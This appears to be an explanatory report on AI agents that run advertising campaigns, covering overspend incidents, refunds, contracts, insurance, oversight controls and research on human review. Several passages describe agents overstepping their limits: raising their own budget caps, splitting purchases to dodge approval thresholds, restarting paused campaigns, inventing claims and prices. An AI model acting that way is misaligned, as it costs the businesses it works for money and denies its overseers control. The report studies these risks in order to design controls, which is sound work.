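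A business can lose advertising money without customers noticing anything wrong. PPC Land's *Fake order triggers Google Ads algorithm to overspend €32,000 budget* describes how a single fraudulent order caused Google's bidding software to overspend. Some payment methods let a shopper complete an order before the shop has checked the payment. The software counts the order as a sale, treats the advertisement as effective and spends more on it. Reporting a sale to Google only after the payment cleared would have prevented this, but the software would have received sales data later.

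Advertisers who ask for their money back often get only part of it. Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by 'thousands'* reports that after an earlier fault, advertisers had to apply for refunds, which were not guaranteed and could take four to eight weeks. AdExchanger's *How Meta has or hasn't responded to a major account overspend error* quotes six agency executives whom Meta had told to expect about half to two-thirds of the day's spending back. Buyers with a human contact at Meta had a large advantage in pursuing a claim.

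Even a full refund may come as advertising credits rather than cash. *There's a lot wrong with Google and Meta's non-transparent refund practices*, an opinion piece in AdExchanger, complains that both companies repay misspent budgets this way, though credits are worth little to a business that wants to leave. Refunds for faulty AI-generated images seem no easier to get. Abigail Hogue, a marketer, asked for one after Meta's AI garbled the text and warped the products in a Valentine's Day campaign she had photographed herself. The Next Web reports that she had still not received it weeks later. Meta responded to such complaints by saying that advertisers are responsible for reviewing what its AI produces.

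### How customers respond

Advertisements made with AI do not generally put people off clicking. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied 4,633 advertisements from 202 businesses on Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites. Businesses often test several versions in one campaign, so the researchers could compare AI-made and human-made pictures for the same product on the same days. Across 1,186 comparisons, the two kinds drew about the same share of clicks.

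Clicks did depend on how AI-made a picture looked, as rated by five people. The researchers' estimates imply that an AI picture that looked definitely human-made drew about a third more clicks than a human-made picture that looked equally human. An AI picture that looked definitely AI-made drew only about half as many clicks as an AI picture that looked human-made. People who clicked were about equally likely to buy in either case, so an advertiser that lost half its clicks would probably lose about half the sales from that advertisement.

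The advertisements ran in the summer of 2023 and used an image generator that is now very old. Newer generators make fewer artificial-looking pictures but still make some, according to a summary of the research by the Technical University of Munich.

Other studies found gains from AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) announced research in which a carefully designed AI system drew more clicks than human designers' pictures. In a study of 21,000 consumers, personalised AI videos drew more clicks than still pictures or generic video, reports Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*

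Research from New York University and Emory University is closer to REI's case because it separated pictures made from scratch by AI from human work modified by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the pictures made from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than human designers' work, while AI modification brought no significant improvement. If that is also true of Meta's tools, an advertiser that lets them alter its photographs risks an error like REI's second set of handlebars for little benefit. But the field test was small. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports 105,999 showings, which would produce only about 750 clicks at the click rate in Exner and colleagues' data.

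In the same research, telling people that AI had made the advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. Surveys suggest a similar but weaker effect. Over 30% of consumers polled by CivicScience said knowing an advertisement was AI-generated made them less likely to choose the brand, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*. In a 2026 survey of 500 people, 44% said it would make no difference (Pirc, in *Why AI-Created Advertising Can Hurt Purchase Likelihood*).

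Clicks are a poor measure of whether people will trust a brand next year. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) tried to estimate this by showing 20 video advertisements to 3,000 Americans. Ten were existing advertisements from large brands, and ten were AI versions the researchers made from the same briefs. On average, the human-made advertisements scored 14% higher on an index that predicts short-term sales and 17% higher on one for long-term brand health. Only 25% of the people who saw an AI version were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it, so a dislike of AI itself probably does not explain most of the difference.

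The indexes are predictions from survey answers, not actual sales, and ten pairs is a small sample. Some viewers may also have seen the real advertisements before, which could have helped those brands' scores. The pairs also differed a lot. Both Cheerios advertisements scored near the top of Ipsos's database, which Ipsos attributes to a good brief.

A study of AI models in body-positivity advertising is more relevant to Snag. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* reports that a plain "AI-generated" label did not repair brands' ratings, but the ratings recovered when the brand added that it had trained the AI only on licensed photographs of real people with diverse bodies. Snag could not have said this about pictures it didn't make.

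These studies mostly compared competent advertisements with each other. None measured how sales change after people see a product with an obvious fault, so they cannot be used to estimate how much the bicycle cost REI.

### What agencies and vendors promise

An advertiser that wants compensation has a better chance of negotiating for it with its agency than with Meta. In a typical contract, the agency gives a warranty, or contractual promise, that it will use reasonable skill and care, and the client promises that the product facts it supplies are accurate. Each also gives the other an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, usually from outsiders' claims. For example, the agency might cover the client's losses if a photographer sues over a copied picture, and the client might cover the agency's if a rival sues over a false product claim in the brief.

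Those clauses assume that either the client or the agency supplied each part of an advertisement. Neither supplied a sentence that an AI agent invents, or a change that a platform makes to a photograph after upload. If the agency chose and ran the agent, the client can reasonably argue that the sentence was part of the agency's work. Responsibility for an alteration by Meta is harder to assign, and may depend on who left the setting on. Some clients also forbid agencies to use generative AI without written consent, and an agency could unknowingly break that rule if a platform switches a feature on by default.

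Clients will find it easier to learn what happened once Meta's new disclosure rule takes effect on 3 February 2027. Under *Updating our transparency requirements for ad buying solutions* (2026), agencies will have to disclose a campaign's settings, their fees and the amount they spent on Meta advertising if the client asks. If Meta suspects that an agency has broken the rule, it may give the client the information itself.

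A business that proves its agency was at fault may still recover little money. Agencies commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude lost profits and loss of goodwill. The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability for negligence, but judges are reluctant to do so for a business that could have negotiated better terms.

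Vendors' contracts tend to be stricter. They commonly make no promise that the software's output is accurate, cap liability at the past year's subscription fees and exclude the same kinds of loss. Since 2023, several large AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, have offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over AI output. That protection would help if an agent copied a rival's photograph, but would not cover an invented test result.

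### Insurance

Liability insurance covers claims that other people make against a business. An ordinary policy does not cover sales lost because an advertisement embarrassed the brand, since customers who simply stop buying have not made a claim. Some insurers sell separate cover for damage to reputation, but it often pays mainly for crisis advisers, or for lost income only after events listed in the policy.

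The standard American general liability policy covers "advertising injury", which includes defamation and copying somebody else's advertisement, but excludes claims that goods failed to match their advertised quality or performance. The purifier retailer would therefore have had no cover for customers' claims about viruses even if a human copywriter had written the sentence.

Insurers have since narrowed this cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, and another removes cover only for advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies such as those that protect directors and professional firms.

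The exclusions matter most for claims that the old policies would have covered, such as a defamation claim by a rival whose filters the agent falsely called toxic. A retailer's standard policy would probably cover that claim if an employee had made the mistake honestly, but not if an agent had made it and the policy contained the new exclusion.

Specialist insurers have started to sell cover for AI failures. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses caused by an AI system performing worse than expected. Munich Re offers vendors insurance that backs their promises about how well a model will perform. This kind of policy suits a chatbot whose error rate doubles after an update, but it may not suit a campaign agent that invents one claim in a thousand, because that could be within the error rate the insurer accepted.

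### Who pays for a £200,000 loss

Suppose the purifier retailer hires an agency, and the agency licenses the campaign agent from a vendor. The agency leaves the approval rule off, and nobody checks the advertisements for three weeks, until a newspaper exposes the claim about viruses. The figures and contracts are invented, but the terms are typical.

The retailer loses £200,000 in total. Handling returns and writing off used purifiers account for £60,000, lawyers for £25,000 and the false advertisements for £15,000. The other £100,000 is profit lost over the next year as customers buy other brands.

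The agency was careless, so the client claims the whole amount from it. Their contract excludes lost profit, which removes £100,000 from the claim, and caps the rest at the past year's fees of £36,000. The agency pays that sum and claims against the vendor, which settles for its own cap, a year's subscription of £12,000. That leaves the agency with a £24,000 loss before insurance. Its professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims by clients over bad work, pays everything above the first £10,000.

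The platform delivered the advertisements it received and pays nothing. The retailer's liability insurer also pays nothing, because lost sales are not a third-party claim and the policy excludes claims about the purifier's advertised performance.

| Party | Final cost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | £164,000 | 82% |
| Agency's insurer | £14,000 | 7% |
| Vendor | £12,000 | 6% |
| Agency | £10,000 | 5% |
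| Platform | £0 | 0% |

If the agency's policy had an AI exclusion, the agency would have to pay £14,000 that the insurer would otherwise cover. This would not affect the retailer unless the agency could not afford to pay.

If the retailer negotiated a higher cap of £1 million, it would recover £100,000 but still bear the other half of its loss, because the contract would still exclude lost profit. To recover that half, it would have to get the exclusion removed before signing and then prove that customers left because of the advertisement rather than a competitor's price cut, which few companies could do with only a week of angry comments as evidence.

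If the agency had taken reasonable care, the retailer would probably recover nothing from it and bear the full £200,000. The same could happen if an update had switched on the platform's own tool and the tool had added the claim. Google's terms would limit most claims against it to about a month's spending on the account. Meta might offer advertising credits, which the retailer could spend only with Meta.

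## What oversight firms use

Recovering money after a bad campaign is slow and usually incomplete, so an advertiser gains more by preventing the mistake. Some controls act before an advertisement appears, while others only shorten the time a bad one runs or help explain what went wrong. Most public information about these controls comes from press releases and conferences, where the firms that use or sell them describe them. The firms described below give no figures for how many mistakes their controls caught or missed.

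### Before launch

A campaign first needs an owner. Deaker argues in *Digital Advertising Needs Guardrails For AI* that a person or accountable department should own each automated process, including its bidding rules, targeting and price limits. The digital agency Dept says it works this way, and its technology chief, Jonathan Whiteside, says staff cannot excuse a mistake by blaming AI (Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*). Rohit Ohri, founder of the Indian firm Ohriginal, wants a named person to answer for a campaign's claims and permissions, and somebody to have the power to stop it before release (Financial Express' *Keeping advertising human*).

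Naming an owner prevents the common failure in which everyone assumes a colleague is reading the advertisements, but it doesn't ensure that the owner reads them.

The owner can then decide what the agent may say. PubMatic (2026), an American company whose software sells advertising space for websites and apps, describes limiting agents on its system, AgenticOS, to libraries of images, text, audiences and placements that the buyer has already approved. Such a library would have kept the virus claim out of the purifier campaign, unless someone had approved the claim without asking for the test. It would also remove much of the reason for using an agent that can write its own ads. A list of banned words leaves the agent more freedom but is easier to get around by accident. If the retailer bans "viruses", the agent may write that the purifier "kills germs".

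KSM, an American media agency, has an internal agent it calls "the librarian". Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying* describes it as a gatekeeper for each client's brand voice, where other agents can look up a client's acronyms and campaign names. As described, it would help an agent sound like the client but not check whether a claim is true. PMG, another agency, gives its agents saved documents listing the steps to follow, which make an agent more consistent but are still instructions.

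Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. Adform, which sells advertising software, gave agents 29 abilities on its system, all of them read-only, according to PPC Land's *PubMatic guardrails block AI agents from unapproved ad inventory* (2026). A read-only agent cannot overspend or publish a false claim, but somebody else has to make every change. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) suggests fitting the permissions to the job. A monitoring agent would only read data, a setup agent could prepare a campaign but not activate it, and an agent with permission to spend would have a named budget and stated limits.

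Permissions limit the types of action an agent can take but not their content, so an agent allowed to write advertisements can write false ones. Permissions can also change without the advertiser's knowledge, as they did when Google's connector gained new abilities by default.

### Instructions and hard limits

Suppose the purifier retailer tells its agent to stay within £300 a day. An agent built on a language model receives this instruction as text, along with the product page, the sales figures and its own earlier messages, and uses all of it to generate its next action. The instruction makes overspending less likely, but the agent might still add up the day's purchases wrongly or give more weight to a later message about clearing stock by Friday. An anonymous buyer at the conference where KSM spoke complained that agents reinterpret what a person wanted as they accumulate data.

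When a spending cap is set on the platform, the platform's software adds the cost of each purchase to the day's total and refuses any purchase that would take the total above £300, whatever the agent's reason for buying. Brinsa calls the instruction "a request" and the platform's cap "a control".

The cap is a hard limit only if the agent cannot change it. Meta's connection for outside agents can include permission to edit campaigns, so the agent may be able to change a daily budget in the campaign settings. The retailer needs a limit that only a person can raise, and should test it by telling the agent to exceed it. PubMatic's customers write their rules as ordinary-language prompts, which its software enforces when an agent tries to act. A mistake in interpreting a prompt could cause the software to enforce the wrong rule.

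WPP Media, part of the British advertising group WPP, says it keeps the AI's recommendations separate from the software that carries them out. In Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future*, WPP Media executive Lauren Wetzel contrasts "probabilistic" recommendations, which can vary, with "deterministic" execution, which follows fixed rules. This arrangement works better for controlling spending than wording, because software can compare £310 with £300 more reliably than it can decide whether "breathe hospital-clean air" is a health claim.

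### Spending caps and approval thresholds

Caps can control where an agent spends money as well as how much it spends. Glenniss Richards of the pharmaceutical company Bayer said in May 2026 that Bayer uses caps to stop bots from spending so much on its established data suppliers that too little is left for testing new ones. She did not give the amounts. Caps could also stop the purifier agent from putting its whole budget into one successful advertisement.

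An agent can still waste a lot of money without reaching its cap. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, imagines an agent with $200,000 that moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of advertising. The first useful sales figures arrive after 48 hours, when the agent has already committed $48,000 to an untested decision. Popov proposes a separate "risk budget" for each unproven change. With a risk budget of $12,000, the agent would have to stop after 12 hours and wait for evidence or a person's approval. It could not restart the count by moving the spending to another channel or handing it to a second agent.

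Some agencies also cap the cost of running the AI. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that PMG limits each employee to $50 of AI use a day, while Dept sets limits by team. Brainlabs has a softer limit, and staff who reach it show their work to a department head. These caps protect the agency's budget but don't limit what an agent spends on advertisements.

An approval threshold lets an agent take small actions on its own and holds large ones for a person to approve. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a $20,000 limit that must stop before buying $25,000 of television advertising. On PubMatic's system, the agent then notifies an approver, who confirms the decision with a one-time passcode. The buyer names backup approvers in advance so that the campaign can continue when one approver is away. The passcode creates a record of who approved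 what, but it can't show whether the approver thought about the decision.

An agent could avoid a spending threshold by making two purchases of $12,500 instead of one of $25,000, unless the software counts related purchases together. A spending threshold also may not catch a false claim, because publishing one costs almost nothing. The retailer therefore also needs to require approval for any new health claim, however little the agent plans to spend on it.

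The system also has to block the action until the person approves it. Brinsa's test is whether a campaign can go live before that approval. If it can, the approval is a formality. The system should also require new approval when anyone materially changes the campaign. Otherwise, an agent could get one advertisement approved and then rewrite it. For example, approving REI's original bicycle photograph would not have stopped the altered version.

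### Staged release and a second agent

Many firms begin with a small trial. Deaker recommends keeping experiments, with their limited budgets and close supervision, separate from the systems that run the main business. True Classic took the same approach when it tried its agent on a single campaign.

A trial reveals frequent mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If an agent invents a claim in one of every 1,000 advertisements, a trial of 100 advertisements has about a 90% chance of containing no invented claims. Refunds and complaints may also arrive after the trial ends.

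Firms sometimes report trials too vaguely for others to learn from them. Brinsa criticises an account of a test at the agency group Dentsu, in which an agent reportedly cut the cost of each booking by about 40%. The account also quotes a Dentsu executive saying the team could work 40% faster, but doesn't explain how the two figures are related or what the comparison was. An advertiser that wants to know whether an agent is safe should also decide before the trial which errors to count, since measuring cost and speed wouldn't reveal a false claim.

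An agent that reviews campaigns can read far more copy than a person. Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media has described a setup where one agent builds the campaign, another checks it against the rules, and a person who understands the campaign's purpose gives final approval. This can work well when the checking agent has a clear rule to apply, as the AI reviewer did in Vaid's programming experiment.

The second agent is less useful when it lacks the facts. To catch the virus claim, it would need the retailer's test results and an instruction to reject any claim they do not support. Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. Brinsa recommends deciding which errors the second agent should catch and then testing whether it catches them. A retailer could run this test by planting a few false claims among the real advertisements.

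### While the campaign runs

Alerts tell someone that a live campaign needs attention. PubMatic says its software continuously compares agents' behaviour with the buyer's settings, and sends unusual targeting or recommendations to a person instead of carrying them out. Setting the sensitivity is difficult. Staff will probably start to ignore an alert that goes off 50 times a day. Newman (2026), in *Building an AI agent for ad management*, lists noisy alerts among the main problems, along with confident mistakes and the delay before sales appear in the data.

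Most alerts go off when results are bad, such as falling sales or high costs. They would not have gone off for the purifier advertisement, because its results were excellent. The retailer should also have an alert for an advertisement that suddenly does much better than the rest, so that somebody reads it before the agent gives it more money.

Action logs help people reconstruct what happened. Rise, an American agency, has been testing media-buying agents with a supermarket client since June 2026, using an audit log made by PubMatic. Harry Tong of PubMatic told Digiday that the log records the time and details of every change and how the agent made it. Klaudia Smykowska of Rise says she can ask why the agent made a change and what it concluded from the original brief. Rise has not named the supermarket or published results. Dept says it is developing easy-to-read decision logs and quality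 reports, but had not finished them when Whiteside described them.

PubMatic's log of reasons, a separate product from May 2026, must list the options the agent rejected and any assumptions it did not verify. An entry showing that nobody had confirmed the purifier's virus test would have been very useful to the retailer. But a language model also writes the explanation, which may not describe what produced the decision.

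PPC Land identifies two more weaknesses. PubMatic's controls cover only purchases that pass through PubMatic, so an advertiser using several platforms has to combine several kinds of log. PubMatic also supplies both the agents and the log of what they do, and its announcement mentions neither an outside check nor a format for exporting the log. An advertiser in a dispute with its vendor would want its own copy. A complete log can also hurt the advertiser, for instance by showing that an employee received an alert and did nothing for three days.

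Rollback, which restores earlier settings, works well for a bid or a budget, but Deaker warns that it may be much harder for systems that keep learning. If the retailer deletes the virus claim, the platform's software may still favour the kinds of people who responded to it. Rollback also cannot undo emails already sent or advertisements customers have already seen.

A stop switch should cut off the agent's access and then pause the campaign. Cutting off access prevents further changes, but advertisements already on the platform keep running until the campaign is paused. Access has to be cut off first because an agent that still has it might restart the campaign. The retailer should practise both steps. If only the marketing manager can use the switch, it gives little protection while that person is asleep. The careful retailer, whose approval rule disappeared overnight, could have used a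 small program that checked the rule every few minutes and triggered the switch when the rule was off.

### How widely firms use these controls

Marketers are more willing to let AI act within limits than without them. In a survey published on 19 August 2026, the research firm NewtonX questioned 500 marketing and advertising professionals at medium-sized and large organisations, most of them in North America, between 19 May and 8 June. PPC Land's *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds* (2026) reports that 90% accepted AI that recommends actions, 78% accepted AI that acts within rules people have set, and 50% accepted AI that acts alone after it has proved its performance. Forty per cent used AI for budgets and bids, and 77% used it for reports.

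People who run campaigns were the most cautious about AI acting alone. About 34% of them accepted it, compared with 58% of those who set strategy.

The respondents' organisations were less cautious in practice than these opinions suggest. About 78% had at least some automation running because a platform had switched it on by default and nobody had reviewed it. When asked who would be accountable for a bad decision by AI, 17% said nobody clearly was. A firm that refuses on principle to let AI act alone can therefore still be letting it do so through a platform's default settings.

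The survey's sponsor, StackAdapt, sells advertising software, and its report ends by promoting a product meant to supply the missing controls. *The AI Delegation Gap report* gives a larger total of 687 respondents because it includes the company's own clients.

Digiday also cites an April 2026 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 56% of companies were introducing AI tools without clear policies on their use. Marketing leaders were less likely than others to put financial controls on their teams' use of AI. Digiday describes the sample as 1,300 senior marketers, but Gartner (2026) describes what is probably the same survey as 1,303 people from organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. They were questioned between January and April about several business functions. If this is the same survey, the 56% applies to large companies in general. The figure also covers all AI tools,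 so it does not show how many firms run campaign agents without limits.

### Industry standards

IAB Tech Lab, a non-profit consortium that writes technical standards for online advertising, launched a Programmatic Governance Council in April 2026. In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells ads automatically. The council's members include WPP, Omnicom, Disney, Amazon Ads and PubMatic (IAB Tech Lab, 2026). The initial participants came from agencies, publishers and platforms (MediaPost, *New Programmatic Transparency Initiative*), so the businesses whose money the agents spend had little direct part in the council.

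The IAB Tech Lab's Programmatic Governance Council does not yet regulate how agents behave. According to AdExchanger's *The Tech Lab’s New Programmatic Governance Council*, it was not a direct response to AI, although its co-chair Ben Hovaness thinks the industry needs to address AI early. The council's first document, released on 16 September, is mainly meant to stop sellers from auctioning the same advertising slot several times at once. Compliance is voluntary (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*).

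The Tech Lab's separate protocols for advertising agents, known as AAMP, are more relevant. Under version 2.3, released in July 2026, fixed rules govern every step that commits money, and a person must approve spending outside set thresholds, according to The Desk (2026). This version also records where each price came from, because earlier agents could invent a price when the real one was missing. Another feature blocks vendors that have not passed a compliance check, but PPC Land's *AAMP 2.3 blocks AI agents from inventing ad prices* reports that it is off by default. Version 3.0 is still a draft. No company has to adopt any version, and the standard would not affect most advertising if the largest platforms ignored it.

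A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. IAB's *State of Data 2026* (2026) found clauses on AI risks in about 40% of contracts between advertising partners and projected that this share would double within one or two years. A court might also treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful business does.

Advertising self-regulators have more influence over what an advertisement may claim. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority applies its code to advertisers whether or not they have agreed to it. It cannot fine them, but it can tell them to withdraw an advertisement and, if they refuse, refer them to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law. In the United States, companies take part in the National Advertising Division's reviews voluntarily, but if a company refuses, the division can refer it to the FTC. India's self-regulator, ASCI, has issued guidelines on when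 advertisers should disclose AI-made content. All three generally act after an advertisement has appeared, so they do not replace the advertiser's own controls.

### A control sheet for the air purifier

The following sheet would suit a small retailer that spends £300 a day. The amounts are invented. The owner is responsible for the campaign, and the marketing manager runs it. The platform or a separate program that the agent cannot edit should enforce each limit, and the retailer should keep its own copy of the log.

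| Action | Limit | Approver | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an advertisement using approved claims | Exact wording from the approved list | None | Full text, picture, time and claim number |
| Publish any new wording | Held until approved | Marketing manager | Text, approver and time of approval |
| Make a health or performance claim | Blocked unless a test report supports it | Owner | Claim, test report and approver |
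| Spend money | £300 a day and £9,000 a month | Owner, to raise either cap | Running total, old cap and new cap |
| Move budget between advertisements | £60 a day in total | Marketing manager, above £60 | Amounts and the sales figures used |
| Try a new audience or placement | £200 until refund figures arrive | Marketing manager, to continue | Start date, spending and refund rate |
| Change a price or offer a discount | No permission | Owner, who makes the change by hand | Any attempt by the agent |
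| Give more money to an advertisement selling 25% above average | Budget frozen and alert sent | Marketing manager, after reading the text | Alert, reader and decision |
| Continue after a platform setting changes | Automatic stop if the approval rule is off | Owner, to restart | Old setting, new setting and time found |
| Stop the campaign | Agent's access cut off, then all advertisements paused | Any employee | Person, reason and advertisements then running |

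## Can human review keep up?

A marketing manager can approve every new sentence before it goes out if the agent writes only a few a day. If it writes hundreds, the manager cannot read them all, and marketers disagree about what the business should do then.

### The dispute over approving every action

Elizabeth Harden of WPP Media argues that a person should be in the loop for every task. She said this on an industry panel whose host published a summary in November 2026, according to Brinsa. The marketers whom exchange4media interviewed in August would rather set boundaries, inspect what the software did and intervene when necessary. Amit Mathur of Finolex Cables wants to know what the software changed, why, and with what effect. Prasun Kumar of Magicbricks is comfortable letting AI make high-volume decisions about bids, audience expansion and combinations of pictures and text.

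People at WPP, Harden's parent company, hold both opinions. Amelia Gandar, who leads WPP's work on agent strategy, prefers "humans at the helm" to "humans in the loop", a phrase she associates with passively approving outputs. In *The decisions we give away*, she describes asking an agent for consumer insights without defining what an insight was, and getting polished platitudes back. Defining the term at the start would have helped more than having a person reject platitudes one by one, and she notes that there are too many decisions for people to judge them all.

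The two positions may be closer than they sound. In the arrangement Harden described, a person approves a finished campaign in one decision, however many advertisements it contains. Dentsu's Rebekah Shalit told Digiday that all of its work needs human oversight, but that billing and reporting need less than long-term planning. The two positions differ mainly on whether a person must read each advertisement, and the answer depends partly on how many there are.

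### The arithmetic of review

If an agent produces 1,000 new variants of an advertisement a day and a person needs two minutes to check each, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. The business would need five people doing almost nothing else.

Two minutes is a low estimate for reviewing a video. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) timed people reviewing 15-second product advertisements made by AI. The median review took 2.9 minutes, or 4.1 minutes when software listed possible faults for the reviewer to accept or reject. At those speeds, reviewing 1,000 videos would take 48 to 68 hours.

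Reading a random sample takes much less time than reading every advertisement, but it stops few of the bad ones. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 variants break a rule and a reviewer reads a 5% sample, or 50 advertisements. Each bad one has a 95% chance of being left out, so the sample has only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing any of them. If the same thing happens every day, the chance of finding at least one rises to 92% after five days. Sampling can reveal that an agent has a persistent problem, but customers will have seen nearly all of the bad advertisements by then.

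Choosing which advertisements to review based on risk works better. Suppose software sends a person every advertisement that makes a health claim, states a price or goes to a new audience. In this invented example, the person reviews 100 of the 1,000 advertisements, including eight of the ten that break a rule.

| What a person reads | Advertisements | Time | Rule-breaking advertisements read, on average |
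|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 10 |
| A random 5% | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.5 |
| Every risky advertisement | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 8 |
| Every risky one and 5% of the rest | 145 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 8.1 |

Reading the extra 45 advertisements in the last row catches almost nothing directly, but it is worth doing because it shows whether the sorting works. If the software doesn't recognise "breathe hospital-clean air" as a health claim, a person might come across it only in this sample.

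According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has proposed a similar approach for AI agents in general, in which people see only actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. For advertising, impact is the safer criterion, because an agent can be confident about a claim it invented.

A business can also review the factual claims in its advertisements instead of each advertisement. If the 1,000 variants contain only 60 different claims, a person working at the same speed can check them in two hours. This review would miss an advertisement that misleads by pairing a true claim with a misleading picture.

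### How well people supervise machines

Experiments give good reason to doubt the table's assumption that a person who reads a bad advertisement will stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests start approving them out of habit.

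Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of approval by habit. Claude Code is an AI programming tool that used to ask the user before running most commands. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

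Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But ordinary users behaved similarly, approving 97% of such requests. These users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. That supports Gandar's position, although users may often have rejected plans because of personal taste.

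An advertisement is easier to read than a computer command, but its false claims can be harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied hard-to-spot errors in code. They gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent that did most of the work. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not detect. People found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the work at four or five out of five.

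People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a task with a visible failure, and one of 11 (from only six people) when a correct task came in between. The purifier's virus claim resembles these hidden faults because it reads well, passes the platform's checks and sells.

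Reviewers also catch some types of mistake more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the written rules to recognise. By analogy, a reviewer would probably notice REI's extra handlebars but could easily pass a health claim that needs test evidence. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference, although it was only 75p. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than those who were sceptical of it.

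Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. That would be a poor trade for advertising, since wrongly holding a good advertisement usually does much less harm than publishing a false one. An agency should therefore let its reviewers reject an advertisement without writing a replacement.

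Expertise helps, but the evidence on how much is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%. However, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists overseeing an AI mostly caught its invented findings and made fewer errors overall with its help. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks that matched their real work.

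An experienced marketer is therefore likely to do better than a paid tester. But the person approving a purifier advertisement may have no test report to check it against, whereas a cardiologist can compare the AI's statement with the patient's results.

The best evidence from advertising is an audit at Amazon. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports that human reviewers accepted 97.21% of 150,000 AI-written advertisements and rejected the rest. A second check of a sample found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. Liu and colleagues combine these figures into an error rate of 3.71%, which they consider evidence that the reviewers were trustworthy.

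The same figures imply that the reviewers caught only about 40% of the bad advertisements. They wrongly accepted about 2.9% of all the advertisements (3% of 97.21%) and correctly rejected about 2.0% (71% of 2.79%). The estimate is rough because the 3% is rounded. Also, nearly half of the rejections were for irrelevance and only 14% were for overclaiming. At a 40% catch rate, reading all 1,000 advertisements in the invented campaign would stop four of the ten bad ones. Reading only the 100 risky ones would take a tenth of the time and stop about three.

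Sorting by risk might also make the reviewer more alert. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people miss more faults when faults are rare, and that adding reviewers helps less than it should because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, sorting raises the share of bad advertisements in the reviewer's queue from 1% to 8%.

Reviewing advertisements one at a time can miss some faults. A person could approve every version of a job advertisement without seeing that the platform shows it mostly to men, because the skew appears only in the totals. Even people who make decisions about individuals may not correct a biased system. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, found that HR and banking professionals were just as likely to follow recommendations from an AI that was not designed to be fair as from one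 that was.

### What automated checking adds

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. The human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Adding a reviewer like them after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Automated checks can also direct a person's attention. Agarwaal and colleagues had reviewers look at 60 video advertisements with the software's findings on screen, and two reviewers later looked at the same advertisements without them. Reviewers said the product looked wrong in 58% of scenes with the findings and 26% without. For the one person who reviewed the advertisements both ways, the share of scenes marked hardly changed over the course of the review with the findings. Without them, it fell from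 25% in the first 20 advertisements to 12% in the last 20, and the typical review shrank from 4.4 minutes to 1.5.

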